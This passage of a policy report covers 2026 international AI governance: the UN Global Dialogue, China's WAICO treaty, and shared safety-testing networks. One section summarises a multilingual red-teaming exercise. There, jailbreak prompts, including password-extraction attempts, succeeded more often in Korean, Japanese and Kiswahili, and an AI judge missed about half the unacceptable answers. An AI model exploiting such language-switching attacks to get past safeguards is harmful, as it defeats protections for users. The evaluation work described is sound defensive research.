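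The last of these closely resembles the severe-risk language of the Seoul statement. Groups that want an end to extractivism and groups that worry about engineered pandemics could support the same ban, and the common claim that only rich countries have a frontier agenda doesn't fit this record. But the coalitions define safety more broadly than the summit hosts did. They want minimum performance standards for different population groups in hospitals, courts and welfare offices, tests by local researchers, and recognition that intimate deepfakes are a safety failure. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence include human rights and children, but not precaution or the bans.

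The coalitions also complained that the meeting offered too few chances to talk directly with governments and had too few women and Indigenous speakers. They asked for help with visas and for a way to comment without traveling. In the closing plenary, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of internet activists, warned against treating AI as a blank slate. *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) points to two decades of UN internet forums in which governments and civil society had already learned to work together.

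### The proposed fund for AI capacity building

The UN's expert advisory body recommended a global fund for AI capacity in its 2024 report. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or resources such as computing time, and the fund would provide shared computing power, data and testing tools to countries that lack them. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to set out options for voluntary financing. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres named a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one percent of a single technology company's yearly revenue.

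The fund was still a proposal in September, when the Congolese prime minister backed it. The co-chairs' areas of convergence include "sustained investment" but do not mention a fund or specify an amount. Contributions from governments and companies would be voluntary, and the US government is unlikely to contribute because it opposes the panel.

Three billion dollars would not close the gap in computing power. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, it would buy about 96,000 chips, or roughly half a percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with nothing left for buildings and electricity. Divided equally among 118 countries, it would give each about $25 million. For AI safety, the split between chips and staff may matter more than the total, because $25 million is a small sum for a data center but could fund years of work by a team that reads incident reports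 and tests chatbots in local languages.

A fund might also help coordinate existing aid. UN agencies run 623 capacity-building initiatives, but only 87 involve more than one agency, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A ministry looking for help has to search through the offers of 66 bodies. The UN launched an improved online directory in Geneva, which is a much cheaper way to make that search easier.

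Finlay and Bogantes have proposed a much narrower fund, which would pay for delegates and researchers from poorer countries to attend the Dialogue. A trust fund already does this for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

### Can talks open to everyone prepare rules?

Supporters of universal talks don't expect them to produce rules soon. They argue that governments need a shared understanding of the facts, and some common vocabulary, before they can agree on duties. A government that distrusts American or British test results may accept the same finding from a panel whose members come from every region. The early years of the climate precedent are encouraging, since governments founded the IPCC in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and they adopted the UN climate convention in 1992.

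There is some early evidence of this effect. Tanner and colleagues report that at a private discussion Brookings held after Geneva, several experts credited the panel with moving the UN's account of AI beyond capacity building into safety and security. More than one saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for "Global South" governments to influence AI governance. Participants also noticed that the panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report* describe similar risks. But Bengio chairs both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

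The timetable supports the critics. Three years will have passed between the Compact and its review, and by then governments plan to have, at most, an understanding of which subjects deserve priority. Norway and Finland published a call for mandatory testing, with the backing of 20 countries, without such a process. The climate precedent also supports the critics, since almost every state joined the 1992 convention, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Other experts in the Brookings discussion found the Geneva talks abstract and doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

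The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. The need for broad agreement had already led to a weak text in New Delhi.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, as the vote of 117 to 2 showed, so the charge that universal talks are easily blocked is only partly right. The "common understandings" are more vulnerable because governments have to agree on them, and one determined delegation can weaken the wording. Other states can outvote the United States, but doing so achieves almost nothing for developer testing. For incident reporting, however, a common form used by 150 health ministries would be valuable even if the United States ignored it.

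Bogantes's five items are therefore a better program for the Dialogue than a treaty on frontier AI. Governments with frontier developers would have to negotiate testing thresholds and limits on dangerous development elsewhere, perhaps using the panel's findings.

The Dialogue may end before it has done even the modest part of its work. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York, while the panel's members serve until 2029. Unless governments extend the mandate, the panel will keep writing reports for the Dialogue after it has stopped meeting.

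## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the UN's Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No Western country has joined. The agreement is a treaty, unlike the summit declarations and the Norwegian-Finnish Call, and it provides for a voting council and membership dues. China proposed the organization, will host it, and is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier.

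### From Li Qiang's proposal to China's ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. President Xi Jinping raised the idea at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that November. In June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a notice from CGAIG, an AI governance center at Fudan University.

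Before the signing on 16 July 2026, no country had publicly announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Two weeks later, eight more governments signed in two days. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists those eight, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 signatories. The table sorts them by UN regional group, which puts Russia in Eastern Europe.

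| UN regional group | Member states | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 12: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 3: Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 54 | 10: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | 3: Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
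| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | 1: Dominica |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3: Belarus, Russia, Serbia | 1: Georgia |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |

China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, but its spokesman did not name the newest one (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the earlier 37 members cover nearly half of the world's population. Their combined population is closer to 40 percent of the world's, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that combined population.

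The agreement doesn't bind anyone yet. It takes effect after three states ratify it, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the text article by article. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, in a decision published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify, which left two more ratifications needed. The headline that China's state news agency, Xinhua, ran the day after the signing, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), was therefore premature.

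### Aims, organs, votes and money

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, create a fair and non-discriminatory environment for its development, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Its work covers only civilian uses. WAICO is to match members that need AI with suppliers, build skills, support open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to help align its members' efforts with the UN process.

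The organization's two organs are the Council, which makes decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects its chair, taking geographical balance into account. It can also set up working groups and admit non-member states and international organizations as observers.

Two-thirds of all members must be present for a decision, which they make by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide, and China has no veto. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if all 29 original signatories became members, but the correct figure is 14, because the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and as few as 18 votes could pass a proposal.

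Magliveras also worries that in the first months, if only three states had ratified, two would make a quorum and one favorable vote could decide. This could happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two is short of two-thirds. The underlying concern is still sound, because a body with three members would be little more than an arrangement between China and two partners.

Members will pay yearly dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes and an extra class for the poorest countries. The Council can adjust a country's dues for its level of development. It hasn't set the amounts yet, so China's share isn't known. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's aims, and it may earn revenue from joint projects.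 A member must give at least a year's notice to leave.

### What members get and what they owe on safety

China's clearest offer is training, with about 5,000 places planned, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The training would run through cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN and BRICS. Some places will probably go to countries outside WAICO, since the African Union includes Nigeria, Ghana and Egypt, which are not among WAICO's 37 members. A government may therefore be able to get its officials trained without joining. If all the places went to members, each would get about 130 on average. Xi also announced an AI-based weather warning system.

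The second offer is technology. Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference, and Chatham House treats the timing as part of the offer, since the model is close to the frontier and much cheaper to run than its American rivals. But according to the same analysis, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. As Magliveras describes it, the agreement would not guarantee members access if China restricted downloads.

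The third is a vote on standards and rules, which most members have never had in the AI policy community. Only four of the 37 members (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) signed either the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministerial statement.

In return, members owe dues and very little else. Magliveras describes no duty to test models before release, report incidents or protect model weights. The safety language is in the statement of purposes and imposes no specific obligations. An earlier proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, would have given WAICO authority to harmonize safety standards. The governments instead signed an agreement for a much weaker body that coordinates standards and shares good practice.

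Safety has also become a lower priority for the organization. In 2025 Ma put guidelines first. SESEC lists the organization's three priorities as capacity building, matching supply and demand, and support for the UN. In November 2026 the foreign ministry spoke of practical cooperation and capacity building for the "Global South". Xi did tell the Shanghai conference that AI needs laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems and must stay under human control. Chatham House reads "human control" in China's case as control by Communist Party bodies. That may well be how it works in China, but a system for monitoring dangerous failures would be useful to Zambia whichever body runs the Chinese one.

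So joining WAICO, like endorsing the New Delhi declaration, is almost no evidence that a state has adopted a safety measure.

### Three countries in both groups

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have joined both WAICO and the Norwegian-Finnish Call for mandatory testing of frontier models, so governments have not had to choose between a Chinese camp and a Western one. All three signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July and were on the President of the Republic of Finland's list of 20 countries when the Call appeared on 21 September. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the Call at 26 countries four days later, and about 30 had signed by early November, so the overlap could be larger.

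Most of the Call's 20 signatories were Western countries, none of which joined WAICO. Nine signatories at launch were non-Western, and three of them were WAICO members. If those nine had been picked at random from their own regions, about two would have been members. Among non-Western states, then, there is no sign that joining one kept a government out of the other, though the numbers are too small to show more than that.

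All three countries had already joined the Chinese project when Norway and Finland sought signatures, and neither side rejected them. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading global institution for AI. Two months later, Kazakhstan backed a text asking UN members to explore a new AI institution.

Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts. Before the signing, Basu (2026) found in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that developing countries avoid ideological quarrels and deal with China, the EU and the United States as it suits their own digital plans. That description still fits, but Basu's statement that these countries had not backed China's new institutions is now out of date.

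Computer chips are the exception. Pax Silica is an American-led group formed to protect supply chains for chips and computing equipment. GovConExec, a US trade publication, names 14 of the group's members as of May 2026, none of which is in WAICO. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica but not WAICO, while seven of ASEAN's other nine members (all but Thailand and Timor-Leste) joined WAICO.

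This doesn't prove that Washington or Beijing forbade anything, because Singapore and the Philippines were already close American partners. But a government with a stake in advanced chips, unlike Lesotho's, has something to lose by annoying the United States. The claim about camps seems roughly right for hardware but wrong, so far, for political statements about safety. It could become right for safety too if either side began to require tests that the other refused to recognize. The Western side isn't a single camp either. Norway and Finland are in Pax Silica, but they wrote the Call, which the US government doesn't want to join.

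### A seat at the table or an instrument of influence

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South". Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership reflected the country's commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

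The neglect is real, since 33 of the 37 countries had no part in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak Asian studies institute CEIAS, its researcher Veronika Blablová argues that countries also have reason to join because American policy on access to frontier models has changed so quickly that China may look like the more predictable partner.

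Still, Okolo and Raji's objection to agreements that others have already drafted may apply to WAICO too. Magliveras calls the organization a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Neither Ethiopia nor Lesotho has said publicly that it changed a clause before July.

The less friendly readings of WAICO differ in their predictions. Basu expects China to use it to settle positions among friendly governments and then bring them to the UN as a bloc. Thirty-eight votes are about a fifth of the General Assembly, which is useful but far from a majority. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, thinks China would gain influence by training officials and building networks until its preference for state control over information looks like normal practice, though Caster considers this still more ambition than fact. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital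 divide, expand global influence*, Shinan Hao, a scholar at Shanghai International Studies University, expects Chinese firms to gain a "first-mover advantage" in new markets. Hao also warns of friction with Western countries that suspect China of exporting its standards.

*Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, describes WAICO as a way to turn access to Chinese AI into long-term influence. The service is hardly neutral, since Russia is a founding member of WAICO, but others share its view, though they state it less bluntly.

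Blablová's version is the most convincing. It holds that, on present evidence, WAICO is mostly a framework for aid that China already gives country by country, and that Chinese norms are more likely to spread with Chinese models and infrastructure than through WAICO documents. If that's right, the text of the agreement matters less than which models and infrastructure ministries install. As an example of what could come with them, Basu describes a Chinese model that censors material on the right to protest wherever someone runs it.

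Beijing can't switch off an open-weight model that a ministry has downloaded. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, points out that no company can charge much for a model anyone can copy. But retraining the model takes skilled people, and a ministry that lacks them will either run it unchanged or rent it from a Chinese cloud company, which can cut off access.

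The two readings are compatible. An aid program can meet a real need and also serve the donor, as American programs have for decades. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, says that the United States prefers trusted networks and conditional access, while China prefers broad participation and the spread of its own models and standards, and that both seek geopolitical advantage. For AI safety, the main question is whether WAICO would lock its members into standards that other countries can't use.

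No WAICO standard exists yet, so the split is a forecast. The risk is real, since the agreement includes coordinating technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists this first among WAICO's functions. The RCC is the communications body of the post-Soviet states, six of which are WAICO members. The agreement also promises interoperability. A good early test would be whether a Brazilian, French or American model can meet the first WAICO standard without Chinese software or a Chinese testing laboratory.

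The matching platform will also provide evidence on whether WAICO is a sales channel for Chinese firms. If it lists suppliers from many countries and members buy from several of them, that charge will be much harder to support. If nearly every contract goes to a Chinese firm, that is weaker evidence for the charge than it looks, because Chinese models are cheap and might have won anyway. Contracts that make training or computing power conditional on a purchase would be much stronger evidence.

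Interpreting UN votes requires similar care. Cuba and Belarus voted with China long before WAICO existed, so their agreement afterwards isn't evidence that joining changed their votes. It is more informative to compare Kenya, Senegal and Brazil with similar countries that stayed out, such as Ghana and Colombia. If the members' votes on AI moved toward China's after they joined and the other countries' votes didn't, that would be good evidence for Basu's argument. It would also help to know who pays most of the budget and whether the Council ever passes something China opposed.

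### Could WAICO spread safety measures?

On membership alone, WAICO is well placed. It includes 33 states that the first two summits did not, and it has a Council that meets every year, a permanent secretariat (which the summits lack) and a government willing to pay for training. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that China plans to expand it greatly, mainly in the "Global South".

How useful that is depends on the measure. It could help a lot with defense against misuse, which requires every state to take part. If even a tenth of the 5,000 training places went to people who secure hospital networks or test chatbots in local languages, that would be 500 specialists, many of them from countries that now have very few. China could do this without amending the agreement.

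Incident reporting is harder because Russia and Iran are members, and few health ministries would want to tell a group that includes them about an unfixed security flaw in their computers. Reports of wrong medical advice or faulty benefit decisions are much less sensitive, so a shared form could cover those first. The form would be most useful if it matched whatever the UN's Global Dialogue adopts, so that a country such as Kenya didn't have to report the same error twice.

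China is the member that matters most for developer testing. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could make the world safer if it encouraged more rigorous tests. The other members have some bargaining power because Beijing wants them to use Chinese models. They could ask for published test results, in their own languages, before their ministries install anything, but it's less clear that many would. A government that joined for cheap technology may not want to begin by questioning it, and China may not welcome such requests.

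Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are the natural countries to ask, since their leaders have publicly called for mandatory testing. They could propose a working group on mandatory testing at the Council's first session, perhaps starting from the framework that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They have to ratify the agreement first, because only members can vote.

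## Networks that share safety testing: Kenya, ASEAN and the Global South network

Kenya would bring some experience to a WAICO working group on testing. Its evaluators have already helped to check how two AI models behave in Kiswahili (Swahili). Kenya didn't need to build a large institute to do this, because Singapore supplied the software and ran the models, and Kenya provided people who could read the answers.

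Sharing safety testing is probably the quickest way for a state with little money to gain some ability of its own to check AI systems. Kenya did this through an international network of government testers. Southeast Asian governments have agreed to create a regional network, and research groups from several developing countries launched another in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Kenya in the network of safety institutes

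The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024). Kenya was the only African member and by far the poorest.

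The United States was the first chair. Members spent two days on AI-generated content, testing foundation models (general models that others build products on) and the risks of advanced systems, Kenya News Agency reported. They also agreed on six principles for assessing risk. One was reproducibility, meaning that a second team should get the same result if it repeats an assessment, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

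By January 2026 the group was calling itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "institutes" and "safety"; the American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name arguably describes the group better, since its members measure models and have no joint power to stop anyone from releasing one.

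Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, praised the network in San Francisco. But fifteen months later he told an audience in New Delhi that Kenya was still its only "Global South" member and that a model of cooperation that left out most of the world was "not acceptable", according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

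Kenya's best-documented contribution is to a joint test of AI models in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). All ten founding members except the United States took part. The final report names 46 contributors, of whom about a dozen appear to be from Singapore and four from Kenya.

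### How the multilingual test worked

Developers train and test their models mostly in English, which may leave gaps in the safeguards for other languages. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information gives this as the reason for the exercise in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail for another government to copy it.

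The evaluators took 699 English prompts from three public collections. Of these, 251 were attempts to jailbreak the model, for instance by getting it to reveal a password. Another 148 concerned private information. Violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations had 100 prompts each. Some prompts were innocent questions.

They then machine-translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. A third AI model, the "judge", marked whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People fluent in each language then marked the answers too, and their marks overrode the judge's.

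The testing takes a modest amount of human work. Running a full set of 699 prompts on two models produces 1,398 answers per language. At three minutes each, one person could mark them in about 70 hours, and a second person could check them all in another 70. Translation adds to this, but a government that can't afford an AI safety institute can usually spare two people for a month.

### What happened outside English

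Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The two models, which Vij and colleagues call A and B, gave acceptable answers 85.1 and 73.7 percent of the time on average, and in every language both stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of their English results. Japanese and Mandarin also lagged, so the weakness wasn't confined to languages with little training data.

Jailbreaking produced the worst results. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. The Korean evaluators compared answers to the same attacks in Korean and English and found 127 cases in which the content differed. In 98 of these the attack worked only in Korean, and in 29 it worked only in English.

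Privacy was an exception, with English answers scoring about 8 percent below those in the best other language for Model A and about 14 percent below for Model B. Models tend to be less safe outside English, but this doesn't hold for every harm, so a ministry would have to test for the particular harm it worries about.

The scores are harder to interpret because an "acceptable" answer had to be relevant as well as safe. A nonsensical reply to a request for criminal advice would fail this test even though it wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. Nonsense was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, so part of the gap in those languages may reflect poor comprehension rather than weak safeguards, and the two problems need different fixes.

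The Kenyan evaluators found both problems. The models answered some Kiswahili prompts in English or repeated the prompt. When one prompt asked what to do after someone hacks your online tax account, the model explained how to view past tax transactions. In other cases, the English answer was a clear refusal, while the Kiswahili answer gave part of the forbidden information before refusing. One answer included a secret word after stating that the model would not reveal it.

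An AI judge used without human markers would have missed many of these failures. The Japanese evaluators published the full comparison for 400 prompts put to each of two models. Human markers found 111 unacceptable answers among the 800, and the judge caught only 52. A government relying on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of 6.5 percent instead of about 14 percent. In many of the missed cases across the ten languages, the answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

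The human markers could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced their marks. Most languages had only a few markers, and the published results come from a single run.

The scores are also old. Both models date from 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented early results in Paris in February 2025, almost a year before the full report appeared. Newer models are far more capable, and their safeguards in Kiswahili may be much better or may have new weaknesses. Vij and colleagues say the method mattered more than the scores, and newcomers can reuse it. Singapore has also run its own exercise on how models handle Asian and Pacific languages and cultures, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

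The results are much less useful to Kenya because the report does not reveal which model is A and which is B. In Kiswahili, the two differed by up to 31 percentage points on some harms, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them would have found the names more useful than anything else in the report. Anonymity is understandable in a trial of methods, where an unfair ranking could embarrass a company. But if it becomes standard practice, governments will pay for tests that can't help them choose which models to buy.

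### A reason of their own to test

Kenya can reasonably rely on American and British tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons, without contributing to them. Relying on those two governments works much less well for testing models in Kiswahili. Neither has much reason to check whether a chatbot understands a Kiswahili-speaking patient in Mombasa, and Kenya can do that at lower cost than they can.

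Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who comes from Malawi, gave the New Delhi audience an example of how a model could misread a message. A pregnant woman writes to an advice service that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic. In the local language, the expression she uses literally means that she has thrown away water. A model that didn't know the expression would take it literally and miss the emergency.

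The multilingual test covered five harms, all related to crime, privacy, intellectual property or attacks on the model. It did not cover wrong answers to honest medical questions, so it provides little evidence about the failures that health ministries in poorer countries have most reason to fear.

Companies may well fix these problems for Kiswahili without outside pressure, since it is a national language in several countries and people don't pay for a chatbot that misunderstands them. They are less likely to do so for most of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said her organization was building good data for only 50 of them. She added that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak quite different forms of Kiswahili, so a passing score in the language may not hold across Kenya.

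Rich countries also benefit from safety testing in other languages, because an attacker in London can type a prompt in Korean or have a program translate it. A safeguard that fails in one widely available language is therefore weaker for everyone, and a Kenyan or Korean tester who finds the flaw also helps people who don't speak that language. This is one of the few areas of frontier safety where a country without a frontier developer has something the leading institutes lack.

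For now, the choice of languages depends on the network's members and the people they employ. The ten languages didn't include Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under Canadian law, some of the prompts no longer described misuse. A foreign institute can hire someone who speaks a language, but that person may still apply the wrong country's rules.

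### ASEAN's network

ASEAN's governments declared at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 that they would create the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). It is to include every ASEAN member, from Singapore, which already has an experienced institute, to Laos and Cambodia, which have far fewer specialists. Sharing Singapore's expertise with those countries would be enough to justify the network.

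Participation in ASEAN's AI Safety Network is voluntary, and the network can't bind anyone. Its tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Malaysia would host a permanent secretariat, and a council of senior ASEAN officials would set its direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. The declaration left the question of long-term funding to the digital ministers.

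The opening date has slipped. Malaysia expected the Kuala Lumpur office to start work in early 2026 (The Sun, *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*). In January, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that his ASEAN colleagues had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). But in July, ASEAN's secretary-general said only that the network would open "within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

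Malaysia had made the network a priority for its year as ASEAN's chair. The Philippines took over for 2026 and has concentrated on AI for small businesses. The change of chair may explain some of the delay, although agreeing on a budget among eleven governments is slow anyway. Gobind seems to have foreseen this danger, arguing at a panel in New Delhi that talks about AI risk need a permanent institution to survive changes of government, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He also wanted members to be able to enforce their standards, which might otherwise be strong only "on paper", and to keep enough expertise to anticipate new risks.

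His own examples were online fraud, scams and deepfakes. These suit a regional body because a gang can work in one ASEAN country and rob people in another, and police would benefit from recognizing the same AI tools. Language testing also suits a regional body. The international exercise included Malay but not Vietnamese, Thai, Filipino or Indonesian, though Indonesian is close to Malay. ASEAN's members could repeat the whole exercise in those four languages with the same free toolkit.

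ASEAN members have some hardware for safety testing. In a May 2026 summit statement (ASEAN, 2026), the bloc's leaders welcomed the region's first shared computing facility, which every member can use. Its capacity is 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 quadrillion calculations a second. That equals about four H100 chips if measured at the numerical precision normal for AI, or around sixty if measured at the precision usual in scientific computing. Either is tiny compared with a frontier data center, but one H100 has enough memory to run Gemma 2.

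The network is also supposed to work with companies, universities and ASEAN's partner governments, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. China is likely to be among those governments. In a May 2026 speech published by ASEAN (2026), the secretary-general offered the network's help with shared "regulatory sandboxes" to test whether models comply with rules. In these sandboxes, companies try out products under an official's supervision. Chinese companies supply many of the open-weight models that the region uses, so ASEAN testers should be examining them. The arrangement would be worrying only if Chinese companies or officials could decide which results were published.

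### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI consists of research and civil society groups, not governments. It began at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founding partners are the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, a responsible-AI center at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps.

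Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, told the audience that many developing countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Independent groups close to the places where people use AI could, she argued, find failures that a laboratory would never see. She announced five projects to launch over the following year:

- tests of how models perform in many languages
- a classification of the ways AI harms women, so that incident databases can record them consistently
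- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

The health project comes closest to filling the gap in the international test. The classification of gender harms would also help with incident reporting, since two countries can combine their case counts only if they use the same categories.

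Aneja's timetable runs to early 2027, so it is too soon to judge the network by its output. Its main support so far comes from the Indian government's AI program, whose representative, Abhishek Singh, promised help, and from Microsoft, which offered infrastructure and data. Natasha Crampton, the company's head of responsible AI, said its hardest problem was extending careful local testing to thousands of languages, and that evaluators must repeat their tests because a system's behavior changes after release.

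Thigo called the network "timely but also late". He asked for regional branches, a yearly exercise in which testers attack models to find weaknesses, and a safety report written from the "Global South". Aneja replied that she was already planning regional hubs. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras center, worried that several safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China, and wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. His concern is reasonable, because if each network writes its own Kiswahili test, the few people able to mark the answers will have to repeat the same work for each one.

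### What a state can borrow from a network

Computing power is the easiest thing for a network to share. Only one member needs to run the models, as Singapore did, and the others can read the answers on ordinary laptops. Thigo listed access to computing power among the main obstacles for researchers in developing countries. It surely is one for researchers who work alone, but it shouldn't be for a government that takes part in a joint exercise.

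Staff are harder to share than Moonshot or the marking guide. The Japanese figures show why someone fluent in the language still has to read the answers. Singapore's evaluators chose their AI judge partly for its low cost, and a 2026 model might miss fewer failures, but Kenya would need Kiswahili speakers to check whether that holds in Kiswahili. Someone also has to decide what to test and explain the results to a minister. A network can train these people, but if it employs them for long, the ministry will be as dependent as before.

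No network described here gives its poorer members a right to see a model before release. The multilingual test didn't require early access because anyone could download both models. Thigo complained that colleagues who evaluate models have to do so from the outside. With closed models, they can test only what the public can use and must otherwise rely on what the developer chooses to publish. By February 2026, 25 organizations in nine countries had filed reports under the Hiroshima code of conduct, according to Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD.

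Kenya could partly get around this by giving Kiswahili prompts to Britain's institute, which already tests some models before release. Kenyan markers could then read the answers under a confidentiality agreement, without handling the model. The network has already tried dividing the work this way, but the developer would have to agree, and companies have been wary of letting more people see unreleased systems. Testing after release would still matter, because the clinics and schools use the released version.

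A network may become less independent as it grows. Most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice president, told the panel with Gobind that developing countries needed to work closely with companies that have teams attacking their own systems. He is right that these companies have much of the expertise, but a company that pays for a test or lends the engineers may also sell the model being tested.

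A sponsor's influence over which harms are tested and whether the report names the model is probably a greater danger than falsified results, and it is harder to notice. Thigo similarly argued that benchmarks are not neutral and that a handful of institutions should not define what safe performance means. A network could protect itself by naming the models and by fixing the prompts and the publication date before any sponsor sees a result. Taking money from several sources would also help, though a new network can't always choose its funders.

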